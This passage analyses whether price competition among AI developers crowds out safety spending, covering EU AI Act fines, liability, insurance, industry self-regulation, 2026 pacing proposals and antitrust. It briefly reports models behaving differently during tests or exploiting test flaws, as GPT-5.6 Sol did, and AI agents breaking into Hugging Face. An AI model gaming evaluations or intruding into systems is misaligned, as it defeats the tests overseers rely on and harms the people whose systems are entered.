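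A short product life, by contrast, makes a delay harder to justify financially. If rivals will overtake the model six weeks after its planned release, a withdrawal can cost at most six weeks of sales, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of withdrawal by at least 33 percentage points. If the harm falls on outsiders and nobody makes the developer withdraw the model, the developer has no such loss to avoid.

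Customers value some AI safeguards more than others. A company that uses a model to answer its own customers wants fewer wrong answers and can count them. But people whose requests a model refuses may switch to a less strict competitor, much as drivers look for a garage with an easier test. The pressure to refuse fewer requests grows with the number of rivals, even if prices stay the same. Evidence on luxury-car owners in New York suggests that this pressure is weaker when customers are slow to switch, such as businesses with long contracts. Evidence on new garages there suggests that it is strongest for developers still looking for customers.

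Inspection of AI models is much weaker than inspection of nuclear plants. METR, for example, depends on developers for access and can't order them to withdraw a model. AI tests can also be easy to fake, like those in New York, because a model may behave differently during a test or exploit flaws in it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Running such tests more often might do little to offset the pressure from rivals.

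Developers differ most in how much cash they have. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, and Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. These companies look more like the large airlines, where lower profits had no clear effect on accidents. Even at the average airline in Rose's study, a 4-point fall in operating margin, the same size as Anthropic's in the third quarter, would be associated with about 4 percent more accidents. The measured effects are modest, though that figure can't be applied to AI.

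Character.AI, before its bankruptcy, was closer to the companies in the studies that found harm. Young developers that must raise money every year or two are also closer to those companies, because they could face a price war just as investors become cautious. OpenAI is harder to place because its accounts are private. Plenty of cash doesn't guarantee careful work, as the poor safety grades of Meta and xAI show.

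Anthropic's computing contracts work much like debt, because it has to pay whether or not customers buy. Its cash could cover the first year's bills, but most of its committed spending comes due later. If demand slowed then, Anthropic would be in much the same position as the companies whose loans matured in 2008.

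## Rules and agreements that could protect safety spending from price competition

A drug company could reach the market sooner by skipping its last clinical trial, yet drug companies rarely compete that way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge the risks, much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and regulators struggle to measure how dangerous a system is.

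A remedy for crowding out has to ease the pressure on developers' money or time, or stop them from cutting safety in response. It also has to keep working as prices fall further.

### Standards that bind every developer

If the law requires a test, no developer can save money by skipping it, and the test delays every developer equally. If a model sells for only three months, a developer that waits four weeks to release it loses about 31 percent of its sales if it waits alone, but less than 1 percent if everyone waits. A common standard therefore prevents most of the sales loss from delay, however short product lives become.

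The cost in money weighs more on small developers. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million per model:

| Gross profit the model earns | Share the tests take | Share if a price war halves the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| $200 million | 5% | 10% |
| $20 million | 50% | 100% |

A price war doesn't weaken this standard, but it can push small developers out of the market.

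Strict rules kept bad generic drugs off the shelves in the United States, but low prices contributed to shortages that left some patients without the drugs they needed. In a 2019 report, the Food and Drug Administration attributed drug shortages to low profits on some drugs and to buyers who didn't reward manufacturers for reliable quality. Of 163 drugs that became scarce between 2013 and 2017, 62 percent ran short after manufacturing or quality problems.

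### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets common duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show they comply by following the code of practice, which includes a guideline of 20 business days for testing. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

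Askell and colleagues worried that companies could escape national rules by moving abroad. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so a developer would have to give up its European customers to avoid the law.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Falling costs make this kind of threshold less effective. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that just crosses the threshold today could be matched next year by one trained with well below that amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that developers can also improve a model by using more computing when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. The Commission can change the threshold or add individual models to the category,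 but it has to identify those models first.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine based on revenue takes a larger share of profit as margins shrink. A fine of 3 percent of revenue equals 5 percent of gross profit at a 60 percent gross margin, but 15 percent at a 20 percent margin.

However, the limit on fines depends on the previous year's revenue, which is a problem when a company grows as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Even if it took in another $2.5 billion in the last three months, its largest possible fine in 2026 would be $150 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much after compute costs about every two days.

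The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. This is a larger threat because the developer's loss grows with its current sales, but a price war weakens the threat by making each sale worth less.

American penalties are smaller still. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes frontier developers publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

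### Liability

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm that doesn't shrink with its margin. If a safeguard reduces the damages a developer expects to pay by 20 cents per million tokens, it saves those 20 cents whether the developer's profit on those tokens is $6 or 50 cents. A good reputation, by contrast, is worth less when each future sale brings in less profit. Liability is a weaker incentive when a developer can't pay the damages, and Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes.

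Victims also have to show who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because developers don't publish full information about how they manage risks. Responsibility may also be split among the developer, the company that built an application on its model, the business that deployed the application and the user.

A revised EU product liability directive, which member countries must apply from December 9, 2026, should help some people harmed by AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but exempts open-source software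 supplied outside commercial activity. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly rely on state law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay in advance for harm it couldn't afford to compensate. A company with $100 million and a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident would pay at least $20 million a year for full coverage. If a $2 million safeguard halved the risk and the insurer lowered the premium to match, the company would save $10 million a year in premiums. Without insurance, the same safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $1 million a year.

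Insurance can protect safety spending only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. They have few past claims to learn from, and because many applications run on the same model, one fault could lead to many claims at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. A month later, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies.

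The American nuclear industry pools the cost of accidents that exceed insurers' limits. Each reactor site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar pool of AI developers would need enough solvent members to cover a large loss, and a long price war could reduce their number.

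If developers with thin margins could choose their own insurers, they might also pick the one that asked the fewest questions, much as New York drivers looked for lenient garages.

### When voluntary standards work

Askell and colleagues contrast two attempts by industries to regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American reactors and spreads good practice, and experts generally consider it a success. Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry, has a worse reputation. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that plants whose owners had joined it released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners hadn't. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear program works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

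Most AI safety commitments look more like Responsible Care. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier AI risks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that weak monitoring and incident reporting make it hard to tell how consistently companies follow them or how much they help. In September 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reports in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which would fill part of this gap.

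Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition for staff can improve safety without any enforcement. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This hiring advantage could survive a price war because it doesn't come from customers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the incentive favors practices that job candidates can see.

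### What an agreement has to change

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to test a new model for four extra weeks. The table shows one developer's profit, scaled so that 100 is what it earns if both do the extra testing.

| | Rival tests longer | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tests longer | 100 | 65 |
| Developer rushes | 120 | 90 |

The developer and its rival each do better if both test than if both rush, perhaps because rushing risks a scandal that would hurt them equally. But the developer earns 20 more by rushing if its rival tests and 25 more if its rival rushes, so it rushes either way.

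Askell and colleagues identify five things that help: more trust that the other side will cooperate, or a favorable change in any of the four payoffs. A fine of 22 for rushing would lower both figures in the bottom row. The developer would then earn 2 more by testing if its rival tests and 3 less if its rival rushes. Testing would be the better choice if the developer were more than 60 percent sure that its rival would test. With a fine above 25, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

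If a price war halves every profit in the table, the gain from rushing also halves, so a fine of 22 is enough without any trust. Thin margins can therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, but short product lives make it harder because they raise the value of a head start. Liability would also help. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they bore some of society's losses from a disaster.

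### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
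2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The other steps depend on the first because a company that can't see whether its rivals are slowing down has little reason to keep its own promise.

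On November 30, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast developers use AI to build better AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's recent flagships have lasted only 6 to 12 weeks, so the delay could be expensive. The company accepted it during a price war and without a binding agreement, which counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, although a poorer company might not have been able to do the same.

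OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, appeared the same day. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI justifies common rules by arguing that a developer that delays on its own can lose ground. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

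#### How to measure the limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure on which developers could base such limits. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

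Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He said a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push developers to put more effort into that stage.

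Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent as fast). If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap didn't cover.

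A limit at the frontier would also do little to stop the price war in cheaper models. Nolan notes that the rival models OpenAI and Anthropic released on September 22, days after both had called for a slowdown, were not frontier models. A flagship might stay the most capable model for longer but still lose customers to cheap models that are nearly as capable.

### The antitrust dispute

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

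A real slowdown would cost customers money, because quality-adjusted prices fall mainly when developers release better models. If every developer released its models six weeks later, customers would always pay what they would otherwise have paid six weeks earlier. They would pay about 6 percent more for the same capability if prices fall at the rate Zhu estimates, and about 34 percent more if they fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

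The companies can reply that supporting an idea in public is not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. The companies have also released competing models within hours of each other, which suggests that they have not agreed to slow down.

A court is unlikely to excuse price fixing on the grounds that competition crowds out safety spending. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to careless, dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition benefits the public. Developers therefore can't lawfully agree to keep prices up, even if they would spend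 the extra revenue on safety.

Agreements on safety standards have a better chance. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else, and that a price war between them mostly benefits consumers. But cooperation in the name of safety can also do harm. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

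In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Some critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. Amodei's promise that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" may reassure investors, but it also adds to the critics'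 suspicion.

Higher profits would be a poor way to improve safety. In theory they give a developer more to lose from a scandal, but nothing obliges the developer to spend the extra money on testing, and rich companies such as Meta have received low safety grades.

The objection to required tests mainly concerns small developers, since $10 million per model would hardly affect a large developer's prices. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does by applying SB 53's strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But cheaper training makes such exemptions riskier, because a small company can soon build what only the leaders could build before. Governments could instead help pay for small developers' tests. Subsidizing their computing in general would be less reliable, since cheaper computing can make a race more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues'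 model.

Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on what it limits. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyze, only the leader waits, while a company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability, which would rise as confidence in safeguards grows, could work similarly. While the leader waited at the ceiling, its rivals, including open-weight ones, could catch up, and the leader could lose much of its margin. A limit on how fast each company may improve would tend to keep the current leaders in front.
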